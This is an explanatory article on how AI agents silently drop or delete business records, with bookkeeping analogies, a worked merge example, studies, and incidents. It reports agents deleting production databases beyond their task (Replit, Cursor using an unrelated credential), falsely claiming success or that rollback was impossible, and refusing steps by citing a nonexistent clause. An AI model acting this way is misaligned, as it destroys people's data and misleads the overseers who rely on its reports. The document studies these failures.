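# Detecting errors of omission when AI agents change business records

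## What is an error of omission in a business record?

An error of omission is the absence of something that a business's records ought to contain, such as a customer who has disappeared from the customer file or a refund that nobody entered. Clerks make these errors, and AI agents now make them too, because companies let agents change customer files, ledgers, support tickets and databases directly. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) starts from the observation that agents already run statements against production databases, the live ones on which a business depends. Omissions deserve separate treatment from an agent's other mistakes because someone reading the records may come across a false entry but cannot come across a missing one.

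### Agents, tool calls, records and state

The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* defines an AI agent as a system that takes in its surroundings and acts on them with some autonomy, using tools when its goal requires them. The agents that edit business records are language models, which read and produce text, and their tools are functions in other software.

A developer first gives the model a list of operations, called tools, and the form of input that each one takes. To call a tool, the model produces a structured request that names the operation and fills in its inputs, for example to change the telephone number of customer 412. Ordinary software runs the operation and returns a result, and the model either makes another request or finishes. "The model never runs anything on its own," according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the documentation for the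 company's Claude models. The model receives only the tool's description and the returned result, so it cannot directly detect a side effect that the result leaves out. The loop ends when the model gives a final answer or stops for some other reason, such as a limit on length, whether or not the job is complete.

The list of operations on business data is often short. Microsoft's *Dataverse MCP Server* describes the tools available to agents on Dataverse, the company's platform for business data. They include create_record, which inserts a row, update_record, which changes a row, and delete_record, which deletes a row after the user explicitly approves.

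A record is a stored item that the business relies on, such as a customer row, an invoice, a ticket or a ledger entry. The UN Archives glossary takes its definition from an international standard, under which an organisation keeps records "as evidence and as an asset". The glossary also defines integrity as the "quality of being complete and unaltered". When people worry about AI making things up, they pay less attention to whether a record is complete than to whether it is unaltered.

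Lecture notes from the University of Scranton define the state of a database as the data in it at a particular time. An agent doing a task changes the records from one state to another. If the agent works correctly, the second state contains everything the task required and everything that should have stayed the same.

### Omission and commission

An error of omission leaves out something that belongs in the records. It differs from an error of commission, which adds something that is false or does not belong there, such as an invented tax number. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, draws the same distinction for legal documents written with AI. A lawyer can see a fabricated citation and look it up, but when the draft has missed a controlling precedent, "nothing in the output points to what is absent".

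*Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) uses a similar division in its tests, which plant three kinds of fault in a PostgreSQL database: a write that nobody requested, the omission of a requested row, and a change to a requested value. The unrequested write and the changed value are errors of commission because they leave wrong data behind, whereas the omitted row leaves nothing.

That planted omission is only one kind. The easiest to picture is a deletion, where the agent removes an existing row. A deletion is silent if it raises no error and nobody hears of it. It doesn't have to be permanent to be an omission, because a row that survives only in a backup is still missing from the records people use to send payment reminders, for example. The UN Archives glossary uses the word "destruction" only for deletion beyond any possible reconstruction, and Kaya and colleagues likewise score the loss that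 remains after the database's own recovery methods have been used.

Dropped state is less obvious. Something that existed before the agent acted is lost in the change, even though the record it belonged to may look normal. For example, merging duplicates can lose data even when the merge works as documented. Salesforce's *Merging Records*, a developer guide for the company's customer-management platform, describes how a merge deletes the duplicate and moves related records, such as contacts, to the main record. Where the two records disagree, the merge keeps the main record's value, even if it is empty. So if only the duplicate had a telephone number, the merged record has none unless someone copied the number across beforehand.

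An empty field is also ambiguous because, unlike a false value, it may be correct. Under guidance for UK government analysts, published as Best Practice and Impact, data is complete when everything required for the purpose is present, even if some fields are empty. A customer's second telephone number may be blank because the customer has none or because a careless merge removed it, and the two blanks look the same. The same guidance has separate terms for a missing item and a missing unit, where the whole record is absent from the data set and there is no blank field to find.

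In the third form, the agent never makes an entry that the task called for, such as a new invoice, a refund or a change of status. Deleted rows and dropped fields were present in an earlier state of the database, but this entry never was. The only evidence that it should exist is elsewhere, in the request, a contract, an email or the memory of the person who asked.

A single mistake can involve both omission and commission. *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (2026), a benchmark of agents in company workflows, reports that several models repeatedly created a new record after failing to update an existing one. The new record is an error of commission, and the update still missing from the old record is an error of omission. The database as a whole can look consistent despite both errors.

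An agent's report can hide either kind. *OfficePrism* (2026), which tests agents on office work, includes a task in which the agent had to turn off a user's automatic email reply. The call returned without an error, and the agent announced success, quoting the stored value and the time of the update as evidence. However, it had stored text where a true-or-false value belonged, and any non-empty text counts as true, so the automatic reply stayed on. A false success is an agent's claim to have finished a task when the system's state shows otherwise. The false statement is in the agent's message to the user, which may be all the user reads.

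### The bookkeeping meaning

Accountants use the term more strictly. Double-entry bookkeeping records every transaction twice, as a debit in one account and an equal credit in another. A trial balance lists every account's balance in two columns, debits and credits, whose totals should agree. If they don't, there is a mistake somewhere.

*Study tips* (Myers, 2020), written for the accounting body AAT, defines an error of omission as a transaction left out of the accounts completely, and gives the example of someone deleting an email before processing the attached invoice. A trial balance doesn't reveal the error, because neither the debit nor the credit was recorded and the columns still agree.

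In a sample trial balance from an OpenStax textbook, the debit and credit columns each total $34,000. The debits include $1,200 that customers owe, and the credits include $9,500 of service revenue. If the bookkeeper had forgotten to record a $1,200 sale on credit, the trial balance would show customers owing nothing and revenue of $8,300. Both columns would total $32,800, so they would still match, and only someone who knew about the sale would notice the error.

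Computerised accounting systems will usually refuse an entry that records only one side of a transaction, according to ACCA's advice to students in *Suspense accounts and error correction*. A bookkeeper who does not know where the other side belongs has to put it in a suspense account, a temporary account whose balance shows that something still needs to be resolved. If an agent posts to a ledger through such software, most of the omissions that get through will be of whole transactions.

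ACCA's practice problem shows the difference between mistakes that affect a suspense account and mistakes that don't. Michelle, who keeps the books of her own small business, finds $1,010 in her suspense account at the end of the year and six mistakes in her records. Four of the mistakes passed through the suspense account and together explain the full $1,010. The other two did not affect it. One is $115 of bank charges that she did not record. The other is $8,980 of returned goods that she entered as a sale, which ACCA treats as two errors because she recorded a sale that did not happen and omitted the return. Michelle would have missed both mistakes if she had stopped checking once the suspense account was clear.

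How much an omission matters depends on what is missing. Myers contrasts a lost receipt for stamps, which is unlikely to matter to anyone, with an unprocessed sales invoice, which means the customer never gets a bill and the business doesn't get paid.

"Error of commission" has a narrower meaning in bookkeeping than in writing about AI and automation. In bookkeeping, it means an entry on the correct side of the wrong account, but one of the right class, such as a heating bill recorded under telephone expenses. In writing about AI and automation, it means anything false or out of place. An invented tax number is an error of commission only in this wider sense.

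### A worked example

The following case and its figures are invented, but merging duplicate customer records is an ordinary task. ClickUp, for instance, sells a *CRM Hygiene Agent* that does this by looking for approximate matches on name, email, company and phone number.

A company's database holds 1,200 customer records and 8,000 invoices. Thirty customers appear twice, under slightly different names. The company asks an agent to merge the 30 pairs and repoint 210 invoices from the duplicates to the surviving records. The agent must also write five credit notes, which are documents that reduce what a customer owes. The database has none at the start. Since each merge removes one customer record and no invoice should disappear, the correct result is 1,170 customer records, 8,000 invoices and five credit notes.

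The agent correctly repoints the 210 invoices and deletes the 30 duplicates, but it also deletes two customers who were not duplicates. The database has a cascade, a setting that automatically deletes the rows that refer to a deleted row. A tutorial from the database company Neon presents this as a way to keep related tables consistent. Here, the cascade deletes the two customers' 17 invoices. The database may not report these deletions. An older version of the documentation from Cockroach Labs, another database company, warns that a cascade does not list the objects it drops.

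The agent leaves the payment terms (the number of days a customer has to pay) blank for twelve of the surviving customers, even though their terms were on file. It writes four of the credit notes but not the fifth. It makes up a tax number for one customer that has none, then reports that the job is done.

| | Before | Correct result | Agent's result | What remains to look at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
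| Customers | 1,200 | 1,170 | 1,168 | No row for the two lost customers |
| Invoices | 8,000 | 8,000 | 7,983 | No row for the 17 lost invoices |
| Credit notes | 0 | 5 | 4 | No row for the fifth |
| Payment terms wrongly blank | 0 | 0 | 12 | Twelve empty fields |
| Invented tax numbers | 0 | 0 | 1 | The number itself |

The tax number is the only error of commission in the records, and it is the easiest error to catch because anyone who doubts the number can look it up. The 12 blank fields are harder to catch. A clerk who opens one of those customers' records will see that there are no payment terms, but can't tell whether the customer ever had any.

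There is no such starting point for the two customers deleted by mistake. The agent made 32 deletions, 30 of them correct, and afterwards all 32 look the same. A total of 1,168 customers is no more suspicious than 1,170. The 17 invoices might have revealed the mistake by referring to customers who no longer existed, but the cascade deleted them too. If the company numbers its invoices in sequence, there may be gaps in the numbers. If it calculates its ledger from the invoices, sales and the amounts owed by customers will both have fallen by the same sum, so the trial balance will still agree. The fifth credit note left even less evidence because it was never in the database, and the customer who was due it is still recorded as owing too much.

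In total, 20 rows are missing, 12 fields are wrongly blank, and one tax number is invented. Someone who read all 9,155 customer, invoice and credit note records still in the database would see the invented tax number and the 12 blank fields, but not the 20 missing rows.

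## How does an agent drop or delete data without any error being raised?

Most silent data losses come from requests that the software can carry out, such as saving a customer record without payment terms or deleting 32 rows when the task was to delete 30. Software raises an error when it cannot carry out a request, but in these cases every component works as designed and the agent receives a message confirming success.

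An agent can drop or delete data without raising an error in at least seven ways, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others. Researchers have run experiments on agents that lose information during a long job and on agents that skip steps. Controlled editing tests can measure the rate of damage from rewriting whole files. The evidence for overwritten records, partial reads, commands with the wrong scope and agents that overwrite each other's work comes from how the software works. It proves that these losses can happen, but not how often agents cause them.

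### Overwriting a whole record

Many business systems accept changes over HTTP, the protocol browsers and other programs use to communicate with servers. The current standard, *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke), defines the PUT method as a request to create a resource or replace its state with whatever the message contains. *PATCH Method for HTTP* (Dusseault and Snell, 2010) proposed a separate method, PATCH, for changing part of a resource, because PUT allowed only complete replacement and several applications needed to make partial changes.

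Suppose an agent has to correct the telephone number in a customer record that also holds a name, an email address and payment terms of 30 days. It sends a PUT request with only the name, the email address and the new number, because those are the fields it has been working with. The server replaces the whole record, so the payment terms are lost. According to MDN's *PUT request method*, a reference page for web developers, the server responds to a successful replacement with 200 OK or 204 No Content. Neither code indicates that a field was lost. The server could reject the request, but only if someone had made payment terms a required field.

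A PATCH request containing only the telephone number would have left the terms unchanged. But the agent may not know which method it is using, because it calls a tool with a name like update_customer, and the tool's developer decided what request it sends.

PATCH can also delete data by accident. A common format for partial changes is *JSON Merge Patch*, an Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) specification that uses JSON, a text format of named fields and their values. A value in the patch replaces the existing value, and a null removes it. Programmers often use null to mean "unknown", so an agent might put null in any field for which it has no new value. The patch `{"phone": "0161 496 0000", "payment_terms": null}` corrects the telephone number but deletes the payment terms. The format also treats a list as a single value, so if a customer has three contacts and the agent sends a list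 with only one new contact, the new list replaces all three.

Either mistake could have blanked the twelve customers' payment terms in the merge job.

### Rewriting a whole file

Agents also edit price lists, exported ledgers and other files. Some tools let them replace a single passage, while others can only save a complete file. To correct one postcode in a list of 1,200 customers with a tool that only saves complete files, the model has to write out all 1,200 rows again. It may skip a row, merge two similar rows or reach its output limit before the end. It may also write "remaining rows unchanged" in place of the rest. The tool saves whatever it receives and reports success.

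When a model copies a whole file, the risk of an error grows with the number of rows. Suppose, for illustration, that it copies each row correctly 99.9% of the time and that mistakes are independent. The chance that it copies all 1,200 rows correctly is 0.999^1,200, or about 30%. An edit confined to one row would have put only that row at risk.

### Acting on an incomplete read

Systems rarely return a long list all at once. A request for invoices might return the first 100 and a marker for requesting the next page. If the agent ignores the marker, it will miss the remaining invoices without seeing an error, because the request itself succeeded.

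In the merge job, the agent might treat any customer without invoices as a leftover duplicate. It requests the invoice list, receives only the first 100 of 8,000 invoices, finds none for a particular customer and deletes that customer. The customer's invoices were on a later page, and the cascade deletes them too. Both the read and the deletion succeed, so neither raises an error.

Partial reads are worse when the agent then overwrites the whole file. If it reads the first 100 rows of the customer list, corrects one and saves the result as the complete file, it deletes the other 1,100 rows.

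*Dude, Where's My State?* (Mehrotra, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example from programming. An agent running on OpenHands, a platform for coding agents, opened a file in a view that cut off a line the correct fix would have changed. It edited the file anyway, and the next test failed. Customer lists seldom come with tests that would catch such a mistake. Partial reads are also hard to count afterward, because the logs studied in the paper show that tool results were shortened, but not always whether the agent needed the missing lines.

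### Losing information as the job goes on

A language model works from its context, which contains its instructions, the results of its tool calls and its own earlier messages. The context has a size limit, and when a long job nears it, the surrounding software may drop the oldest material or replace it with a summary. The merge job came with a list of five credit notes to write. If a summary made after the thirtieth merge lists only four of them, the agent writes those four and stops, and no error is raised because it never tries to write the fifth.

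Mehrotra and colleagues first define the minimum an agent has to remember. They treat two histories as equivalent if every possible later request has the same correct answer after either one. If the possible histories fall into N groups of equivalent histories, the agent must have access to at least log₂ N bits of information about the past to be certain of finishing correctly. Each of the five credit notes is either written or not, which makes 2⁵ = 32 situations with different work remaining, so only five bits are needed to tell them apart. A summary that reads "credit notes mostly done" loses this information because it doesn't record which notes have been written.

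The experiments used artificial tasks in which some steps depended on earlier results, and varied how many earlier results the agent could see. In one task, the agent stored 16 labelled values and then answered 48 questions about them. It answered 99.7% correctly when it could see 16 results and 9.2% when it could see two, although it was nearly always right about the values it could still see.

To check that missing information caused the errors, the researchers tested steps from another task that depended on an unavailable result. Across four models, accuracy was 11.3% when they added nothing, 0% when they added an irrelevant value of the same length, and 100% when they restored the missing result. In one 64-step series of additions, the agent's own arithmetic was correct throughout, but 19 steps went wrong because an input was missing and another 26 because they used an earlier wrong answer.

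Extra storage did not necessarily help. With room for all 16 results that a step might need, a system that discarded the least recently used results scored 41%, while one that kept the latest 16 scored 93.4%.

It is less clear how much of this carries over to ordinary work. In 3,592 real coding runs, each doubling of the estimated amount the agent had to remember was associated with 1.6% higher odds of failure, after adjusting for task length and difficulty. That difference could easily be due to chance.

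Some agents instead keep notes in a separate memory system, which can also lose information. *MemTrace* (Deng, Zhong et al., 2026) traced 160 failures across four kinds of memory to the operation that caused each one. In one system, Mem0, the step that turns conversations into notes tended to keep general facts about the user and drop the details. For a business, that could mean keeping "has special payment terms" and losing "45 days". The study found no failures caused by deleting a note, but this is weak evidence that deletion is safe, because only Mem0 could delete notes and the tests rarely called for it.

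An agent can also stop following an instruction that is still in its context. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) uses "omission constraint" for an instruction not to do something and "commission constraint" for an instruction to do something. An agent that breaks an omission constraint has usually done something it shouldn't have, so the term is easy to confuse with "error of omission". The decay the paper reports is relevant to missing data when the constraint forbids a deletion, as in "do not delete customers with unpaid invoices".

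Gamage ran 4,416 trials in which 12 models worked through a scripted session debugging a web application. At the second turn, each model read a file of eight formatting rules. Three required something, such as an incident number in every response, and five forbade something, such as bullet points. The model had to write a long report at one of six points between turns 5 and 25, and a program checked the report against all eight rules. Some trials also added 20 irrelevant tool descriptions to the context, totalling about 10,000 tokens (word fragments).

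In the trials without the extra tools, Mistral Large 3 obeyed the ban on bullet points in 73% of its reports at turn 5, 33% at turn 16 and 20% at turn 25. It included the incident number every time. The longest trials reached only about 35,000 tokens, well within the models' limits, so the rules were still in the context.

Those figures are for one rule in one model, and the results for the other rules fit the paper's title much less closely. The same model obeyed the bans on headings, on the first person and on the word "however" in at least 87% of reports at every point, though its compliance with a ban on code blocks fell from 100% to 53%. Gemma 4 31B broke no rules in these trials. Qwen 3.5 left out a required closing tag in more than half of its reports at every point, so requirements did not always persist either. Gamage gives no rule-by-rule results for the other eight models.

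The requirements in this experiment may also have survived because the model could copy the incident number from its own earlier responses, an explanation Gamage raises but could not rule out. An instruction to write five credit notes at the end of a job gets no such reinforcement, so the result offers little reassurance to a business worried about work left undone.

### Running the right statement on the wrong data

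Companies often keep a staging system, a separate copy of the production system for testing. Suppose an employee asks an agent to clear old test customers out of staging. The agent writes a statement in SQL, the standard language for databases: `DELETE FROM customers WHERE created_at < '2026-01-01'`. On staging, this removes test data. If the agent is connected to production instead, the same statement removes every customer added before 2026. The database raises no error as long as the statement is valid and the account has permission to delete rows.

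An agent can also select the wrong records within the right database. A search for names beginning with "Northgate" finds the two entries for Northgate Ltd and also Northgate Foods. An agent that took all three for the same company would delete a real customer, which is another way to end up with 32 deletions instead of 30.

The database's reply to a deletion may contain a clue. PostgreSQL, for instance, returns the number of rows removed. An agent that meant to delete 30 customers in one statement and received the number 32 would have reason to stop, although that number would not include any invoices deleted by a cascade. If the agent deleted the customers one at a time, each reply would be 1, so the replies would not reveal the mistake.

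### Two agents overwriting each other

Even an agent that sends a complete record can destroy data if the record has changed since the agent read it. Database theory calls this a lost update. An IETF specification on conditional requests describes the problem for HTTP, where one program can unintentionally wipe out a change that another made at about the same time. In this example, agent A has to update a customer's telephone number and agent B has to change the payment terms:

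| Action | Telephone number on file | Payment terms on file |
|---|---|---|
| A reads the record | Old | 30 days |
| B reads the record | Old | 30 days |
| A saves the whole record with the new number | New | 30 days |
| B saves the whole record with the new terms | Old | 45 days |

Both saves succeed, but the old telephone number replaces the new one, so there is no blank field to notice.

If each agent had used PATCH to send only the field it was changing, both changes would have survived. PATCH doesn't prevent the loss when two agents calculate a new value from the same old one. If a customer owes $500 and two agents apply credits of $50 and $80, each starting from $500, the final balance is $450 or $420 instead of $370.

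HTTP offers a defence through a condition called If-Match. The server can label each version of a record, and the agent's tool can send that label back when it saves. If the label is out of date, the server rejects the change with the error 412 Precondition Failed, according to the reference site http.dev. The agent can then see an error instead of silently overwriting data, provided that the server supports the check and the tool uses it. Without the check, the risk grows with the time between reading and saving. An agent on a long job may save a customer record that it read many minutes earlier and overwrite changes that a clerk made in the meantime.

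### Never running a step

The simplest way an agent can leave data out of the records is by not carrying out a step it was asked to do. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026) counted how often this happens in simulated purchasing projects. The agent received a plan with steps such as requesting quotes and placing the main equipment order, and some steps had to wait for others. Over 44 turns, a scripted user asked for steps out of order, cancelled one and brought up finished ones again. They counted an omission when the agent did not carry out a requested step that was due.

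The number of omissions depended heavily on what the agent had to work from. These are the totals that Zhang and colleagues report for 128 projects of each length, using the open model Qwen3-235B without step-by-step reasoning:

| What the agent had besides the plan | Omissions, 10-step projects | Omissions, 15-step projects |
|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | 35 | 24 |
| Full conversation and an accurate checklist | 0 | 1 |
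| Full conversation and a progress list it wrote itself | 4 | 12 |
| Last two exchanges and up to five similar earlier ones | 157 | 203 |
| Last two exchanges and notes from Mem0 | 299 | 274 |

When the agent had the full conversation, it missed about one step for every four or five projects. It more often repeated a finished step, which it did 70 times in the shorter projects and 64 times in the longer ones. When stored excerpts or notes replaced most of the conversation, omissions became four to twelve times as common. Mehrotra and colleagues studied the same loss of context, but there it led to wrong answers instead of missing work.

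Step-by-step reasoning cut Qwen3-235B's omissions from 35 to 14 in the shorter projects but raised them from 24 to 32 in the longer ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a stronger model, left out 36 steps across 32 projects when it did not reason step by step, but completed all 32 correctly when it did.

Agents also skipped steps because other software gave them the wrong status. In one version of the test, a separate program worked out which step each request referred to and passed the agent that step's status. The researchers then reworded the requests, so that "place the main equipment order" became "the major equipment acquisition". The program matched this to a neighbouring step and reported that the work was already done or could not start yet. The agent accepted the report and did not place the order.

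Blocking an agent's improper actions does not ensure that it takes the required ones. With a blocking program in place, Qwen3-235B still left out 68 steps across 1,280 projects. In 35 cases, the program had wrongly marked the step as not yet allowed. In another 16, the agent tried to record the work but used the wrong code or order number. It declined the remaining 17 despite an instruction to go ahead, and in nine of those it cited a "project terminated" clause that did not exist.

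Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with software tools that changed real files. In 50 ten-step projects where the models had only the plan and the conversation to work from, Qwen3-235B left out seven steps and the smaller Qwen3.6-35B left out five. The tools in this version never failed, so tool failures cannot explain the missing steps.

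## What losses have been documented, and how were they found?

The best-documented losses are whole databases that coding agents deleted by mistake. The owners noticed quickly because an application stopped working or its records vanished. In the three cases with the fullest accounts, they got the data back. Accounts of an agent losing a few rows while editing customer files or invoices are much harder to find. The closest evidence on silent failures is developer Wei Wu's analysis of 22 failures in Wu's own agent system that its automated checks missed.

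### Three deleted databases

| Case | Task | What the agent deleted | Who noticed, and when | What brought the data back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SaaStr, July 2025 | Build an application for business contacts | The live database of contacts | The founder, at his next session | The platform's rollback function |
| DataTalks.Club, February 2026 | Remove duplicate cloud resources | The production system, including 2.5 years of course work | The engineer in charge, within about an hour | A snapshot that Amazon's support staff found, after 24 hours |
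| PocketOS, April 2026 | Routine work on a test system | The production database and its backups | The founder, within ten minutes | The hosting provider's own disaster backups, after about two days |

Jason Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community for people who sell business software. He spent nine days building an application with the agent from Replit, a platform where an AI writes software from users' descriptions. He then told the agent to stop changing the code. According to SaaStr, the agent then deleted 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles. Replit used the same database for development and live data, so nothing separated the agent's experiments from the real contacts.

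When Lemkin returned to the project after ordering the freeze, he found the records gone, according to a Fast Company article quoted in the University of Alicante blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes his complaint that Replit might have "deleted my database between my last session and now". The loss therefore went unnoticed for no longer than the time between two sessions.

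The agent told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database, so a rollback was impossible. He tried one anyway, and it worked. He later told Fortune (2025) that he should have challenged what the agent told him. The usual explanation for the deletion is that the agent "panicked" when its queries returned nothing, but that account also comes from the agent, so it is weak evidence of the cause.

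The Register also reports that the agent created a database of 4,000 fictional people. The article doesn't link this to the deletion, but if invented contacts had replaced the real ones, Lemkin would not have found an empty table.

The DataTalks.Club loss began while Alexey Grigorev, an engineer, was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move a website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. The agent used Terraform, a program that creates and deletes servers, networks and databases and records everything it manages in a file. Grigorev had left that file on his old computer, an error Fortune (2026) calls "a small setup mistake on a new laptop". Without the file, Terraform treated the cloud as empty and started creating everything again.

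Grigorev stopped the process and asked the agent to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile he copied the old list across, and the agent unpacked it without his noticing. Terraform's list now described the production system of DataTalks.Club, a platform for online courses. The agent proposed deleting everything through Terraform, saying this would be cleaner than removing items separately. Grigorev thought this sounded logical and let the agent proceed. The command worked as designed, but because it used the wrong list, it deleted the production system.

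In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, Grigorev (writing as alexeyondata) recalls that he still thought only duplicates were being deleted when he checked the course platform and found it down. The automated backups were gone too. AWS's event log showed that a backup had run at 2 a.m., but he could not open it. Support staff found a snapshot he could not see and restored it exactly 24 hours after the deletion.

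He then counted 1,943,200 rows in the table of course answers and saw that the homework assignments were back. His post gives no count from before the deletion. If the snapshot was the 2 a.m. backup, it would not have contained anything students submitted in the 21 hours before the deletion, and the row count would not have revealed the gap.

PocketOS sells software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and customers. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Jer Crane, describes how a coding agent deleted the production database and its backups. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working on the staging system when it encountered a credential mismatch. It searched for a key to the hosting provider, Railway, found one in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that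 held the database and backups. The deletion took a single request and nine seconds. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging.

Within ten minutes, Crane publicly appealed to Railway's chief executive. He restored the most recent usable backup, which was three months old. The result was closer to an ordinary error of omission than anything else in these cases, because the restored database worked and its records were genuine. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars and the rental companies had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct bookings from calendars, confirmation emails and payment histories in Stripe, a payment processor. PocketOS's own newer customers had no accounts in the restored database, but they still existed in Stripe, which continued to bill them. Comparing the database with Stripe revealed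 which customers were missing, which the database alone could not show.

The data was recovered, although the loss looked permanent when Crane published his account, as Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Crane announced the recovery on Sunday. Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both said it took 30 minutes once Cooper was involved. Railway had kept separate disaster backups at another site. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that the deletion cascaded in a way that made the customer's backups look unavailable.

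Abdelwahab writes that the customer has "all their data" back, while Tom's Hardware reports more cautiously that it was restored "apparently in full". Rental companies were using the three-month-old copy over the weekend, so the recovered database would have been missing any bookings they entered there unless someone copied them across.

In all three cases, the data at first appeared unrecoverable. Replit's agent said a rollback was impossible, the AWS console showed no usable snapshot, and Railway's dashboard showed no backups. Kaya and colleagues, who review the same incidents, observe that a layer the agent couldn't reach saved the data each time. But each recovery also began with a person who knew that something was missing, and a backup can't help if it expires before anyone notices the loss.

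### Later file losses and incident counts

The reports from autumn 2026 mostly concern files. William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, lost his current syllabus and a year of lecture notes after asking Claude to renumber pages. He recovered them through Dropbox, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages*.

The evidence for a bigger loss in September is weak. TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* reports a developer's claim that Claude Code deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds, but the developer's Reddit post is no longer online. Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, adds that the developer had told the agent to change only a test copy, and blames the deletion on a directory junction, a Windows feature that makes one folder a link to another.

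One of the autumn losses may be permanent. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* reports that an agent with access to a production server wiped a finished television season. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show* identifies the programme as *The Challenge* and says its premiere has been postponed.

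Collections of incidents can help find more cases, but they can't show how common those cases are. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* advertises 188 cases in which agents did harm without an attacker. That number depends on where Cyera looked and what it counted as harm, and calculating a rate would require knowing how many jobs agents completed safely. Cyera also has a commercial interest, since it sells data security. Prisma, which makes database tools, cites a case in which a request to add one field led to the deletion of 87 tables because a settings file pointed at production. Prisma describes this case while promoting its own safeguards, so it is a lead to investigate.

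Independent records can also be out of date. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) is dated 27 April, the day after Crane announced the recovery. It lists "significant data loss" but omits the recovery, so a count of permanent losses based on the summary would wrongly include this incident.

### Twenty-two silent failures in one system

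Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, studied a personal assistant that had been running on a single Mac since early March. The system connects language models to WhatsApp and Discord and runs about 40 scheduled jobs, including an evening digest. Wu collected 22 incidents between 9 April and 2 June, counting a failure only if it reached the live system, continued for a time while every automated indicator looked normal, and ended with a postmortem (a full written analysis of its cause). The system had 4,286 software tests and 827 further checks on how it was set up.

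Several of the failures were omissions, and although none involved customer files or ledgers, they went unnoticed for reasons that would also apply to a business database. For example, Wu had written, tested and registered a new daily analysis job, but it never ran because nobody added it to the computer's schedule. A job that crashes usually leaves an error in a log, but this one left no log at all.

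An agent caused another of the omissions when it finished a task and wrote "task complete" in HEARTBEAT.md, a file it treated as a place for notes. But if that file contained any text, the surrounding software instructed the model to reply with a short code whenever nothing needed attention, and then removed the code from outgoing messages. As a result, every message the user sent for 13 hours got an empty reply, although each component was working as designed.

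In the longest unreported failure, backups to an external drive failed for 60 days because macOS denied them access. Wu's diagnostic tools also lacked permission and returned empty results, which the diagnosis recorded as normal. A business searching for missing records can make the same mistake if it does not distinguish a search that found nothing from one that could not read the records.

Wu reports silent failures lasting from 13 hours to 60 days, although the paper also describes a nine-hour outage in which every alarm failed. The 60-day maximum is weak evidence of how long a silent failure can last, because the system was only about three months old when the study ended.

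A person looking at the system's output discovered roughly 70% of the failures, typically after noticing that a digest seemed shallow or that an analysis had not arrived the day before. Software tests discovered almost none, partly because an error that a test catches immediately does not count as a silent failure. The 70% may also reflect an unusually attentive user, since Wu set aside 30 minutes a week to examine what the system was sending.

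That figure is probably too optimistic for missing business records. Wu expected a message every day and could notice when one didn't arrive, but few people open a customer file expecting to see one particular customer out of 1,200.

Partway through the study, Wu reviewed the first 15 incidents to see whether the checks already in place before each one could have caught it. The checks could not have fully caught any of them, but might have given a partial warning in two cases. In 12 of the 15, the problem involved something that no check had been designed to consider.

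Wu then judged that the checks added after each incident would go at least halfway towards preventing the same kind of failure in 13 cases, or 87%. This figure rates the new checks against the problems that prompted them. It doesn't show that the original checks started working, or that 87% of the failures began to recur and were blocked. Failures did recur when Wu repaired only the immediate fault, and one such bug reappeared in eight places two days later.

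Because two field names did not match, 67 of the checks ran an empty piece of code that always passed, so they tested nothing. They passed for months, until Wu deliberately broke something to see whether a new check would detect it, and it did not.

Wu's percentages describe one system with one human operator. Wu built that system and classified its failures, and no independent person checked the classifications. Claude helped build the system, co-wrote the postmortems and drafted the paper. The postmortems are public, so other researchers can examine them, and Wu does not claim that the frequencies apply elsewhere. The examples are stronger evidence than the percentages, because one well-documented case is enough to prove that a job can go missing while thousands of checks pass.

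### Why small losses seldom become known cases

A loss becomes a published incident only if someone notices it, traces it to an agent and decides to tell the public. When an agent deletes a whole database, the loss is easy to notice and trace because the application goes down within minutes, usually while the person who gave the agent its task is still at work. Even Wu's study of silent failures could include only those that someone had eventually found.

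The merge job from the worked example would not cause an outage. The two customers deleted by mistake would stop receiving payment reminders, which customers rarely complain about. If one of them placed a new order, a clerk might find no account, assume the customer was new and create a new record. The old invoices would still be missing. The customer who was due the fifth credit note is more likely to get in touch, because the company is still asking them for too much money. Complaints are therefore more likely to reveal omissions that cost the customer money than those that cost the business money.

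Even a clerk who realised that a customer had disappeared might not suspect the agent, because the merge could have happened weeks earlier and a colleague could have deleted the row instead. If the clerk traced the loss to the agent, the company would have little reason to publicise it. Lemkin, Grigorev and Crane, by contrast, were describing their own projects to existing audiences, and Crane's post drew more than 6.8 million views.

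A made-up example shows how much this can distort the picture. Suppose agents wipe 10 databases and cause 1,000 small losses in a year. If half of the wipes become public but only one in 1,000 small losses does, the published cases will be five wipes and one small loss. Wipes would make up 83% of the known cases but only 1% of the actual losses. Nobody knows the real proportions, so the shortage of published small losses could mean that they are rare or that they are common but unnoticed.

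The same selection affects how quickly losses in the published cases were noticed and whether they could be reversed. Owners who notice a loss within minutes can start looking for backups the same night, as Grigorev did. A company that discovers at the end of the year that a merge removed two customers may no longer have a copy of the records from before the merge, so a small loss can be harder to reverse than the deletion of an entire database.

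## How often do agents damage records in controlled tests?

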